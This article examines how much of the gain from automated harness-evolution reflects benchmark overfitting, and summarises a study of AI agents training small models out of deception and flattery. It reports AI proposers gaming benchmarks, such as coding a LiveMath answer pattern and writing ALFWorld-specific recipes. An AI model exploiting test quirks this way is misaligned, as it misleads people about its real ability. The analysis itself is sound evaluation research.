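The parts add up to the total gain. A language-model agent carries out most of steps 2 and 3, and a person reviews both. The tricks may be direct, such as stored answers, or they may be rules of thumb fitted to how the benchmark's tasks were written. Because some tricks may escape notice, Ding and colleagues call the overfitting figure a lower bound and the remainder an upper bound on the improvement that would generalise.

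In one result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the evolved harness raised a small Qwen model's success rate on the search set by 27.1 percentage points, or 13 of 48 tasks. The harness contained a rule that discouraged large code changes, because the successful fixes in the search had been short. Without that rule, the model solved three fewer tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and giving the original an extra attempt at each task let it solve three more. The remaining seven tasks came from other changes, such as a warning when an edit had not altered any file.

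With the extra attempt, the result counted as a success if any attempt passed the grader. A user without a grader would have to guess which attempt was right and might gain less from the extra attempt, so the method may overstate how much computation contributes here and understate how much the harness does.

### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of three harness-evolution systems, 11 executors and four benchmarks. The gain was significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and extra computation for 14%, which leaves 32%. Averaging the paper's figures by benchmark shows how much they differ:

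| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall 54% therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. It would have been much lower with more software tasks and fewer household ones.

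On CREATE, one evolved harness called the model 20 times for each question. The metric gives higher scores for many good, varied answers, so more calls raised the score. For one executor, the original harness did better than the evolved one when both used the same amount of computation.

A large remainder does not guarantee that a gain will last. For two executors on SWE-bench Verified, the method found no overfitting and no extra computation, but both evolved harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. Their search gains were equivalent to only four and six tasks out of 48. Each harness was also selected for having the highest search score, and the significance test in step 1 does not correct for that selection. Some of the remainder is therefore probably the winner's curse, which none of the three parts isolates.

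### Why a validation set did not prevent overfitting

In 16 of the combinations, Ding and colleagues also scored every harness on a validation set. The proposer saw only the overall validation score, not the individual tasks. After the search, they used held-out tasks to test the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

Choosing by validation score improved held-out results on average but was unreliable in any one search. It gave a better held-out result in ten cases and a worse one in six. The average improvement was 8.0 percentage points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, while results on CREATE got slightly worse.

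One reason is probably that the validation sets were small. LiveMath had 18 validation questions and SWE-bench Verified had 24 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 to 12 points. When many harnesses are compared, one can easily get the top score by luck.

The main problem on LiveMath was an answer pattern shared by the search, validation and test sets, which a larger validation set would not have solved. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was that "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", and that option was always the right answer. All three harness-evolution systems found this pattern and wrote it into code, a prompt or written instructions. Harnesses that used it passed validation and kept much of their gain on the test.

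The trick is visible when the two kinds of question are scored separately. With the evolved harness, the smallest executor correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall accuracy of 60% is therefore a poor measure of its ability in mathematics.

Ding and colleagues also report that in 14 of the 16 cases, the validation-selected harness gained less on held-out tasks than the search-selected harness had gained on the search set. This is weaker evidence that validation failed, because the winner's curse inflates the gain on the search set, so even a perfect choice of harness would often gain less on held-out tasks.

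### When the proposer already knows the benchmark

ALFWorld seemed at first to show good generalisation, because the gains on held-out games were almost as large as those during the search. The researchers had deliberately made the test different from the search. The 50 search games involved placing, cleaning or heating objects, while 75 of the 120 test games were of three other types, such as cooling an object.

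The harness for the smallest executor grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% in the search. By then it no longer used the executor and chose every action without calling a language model, relying on a list of likely places for each object and a fixed recipe for each type of task. It still succeeded in 93.3% of the held-out games.

The code included a recipe for cooling an object in the fridge, although none of the search games involved cooling. According to Ding and colleagues, the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had already learned about this well-known benchmark in training, so it could write rules for games that were not in the search. Holding those games out of the search therefore did not make them an independent test.

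Some of these rules are ordinary knowledge about kitchens, and someone who only wanted a program to play ALFWorld might be happy with the result. Whether it counts as overfitting depends on the goal of the search. The small executor no longer did anything, so the gain is not evidence that it had become a better agent. The gain is also weak evidence that the harness would work elsewhere, because the code relies on the exact wording of ALFWorld's instructions.

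A fairer test would use tasks that were in neither the search nor the proposer's training data, such as a benchmark released after that training or a version of the original tasks with different objects and wording.

### Learning rules on unseen benchmarks

Researchers who search for a learning algorithm usually want it to work on many kinds of task, so testing it on new cases from the same benchmark is not enough. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) searched for a rule that agents use to update themselves from experience. They developed the rule on Atari games, then used it to train new agents on benchmarks they had not used in the search.

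The discovered rule surpassed existing rules on Atari and outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not part of the search. The Atari result is partly a search score, because the search optimised the rule for those games. The results on the other benchmarks are much better evidence that the rule is generally useful, if nobody used them to choose between versions of it.

### What the automated alignment researchers optimised

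*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar separation to research on AI safety. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and making things up. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and then continued the search.

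The study used a different measure at each stage:

| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Guiding the search | Three to five safety benchmarks per fault |
| Rejecting harmful side effects | Three tests of general ability |
| Choosing a method for the final tests | A held-out safety benchmark, which the agents never saw |
| Final test | Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations |

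On each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 40% before training to 70% after it closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the methods they found did not generalise.

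Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for the final tests, so they call it a validation set for that choice and treat Petri as the test. For all ten faults, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, a result that does not depend on how they picked the methods for the final tests. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

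The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Training a different model removes the effect of luck in the original training run. But this comparison used the same held-out benchmark used in choosing the methods, so they could still be partly overfitted to its questions.

Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is a search score, the best of roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues say this selection biases it upwards. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 65-point difference, because if 150 methods were all equally good, the best would exceed the average by that much only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

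A bigger difficulty is that the agents could revise their methods after every score, while the human researchers could not improve the ideas they submitted. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of humans and agents.

In a separate experiment, agents spent a week trying to reduce all ten faults at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Petri itself supplied the score that guided this search, so the improvement on Petri is a search score. Confirming the improvement would take a different audit or human reviewers.
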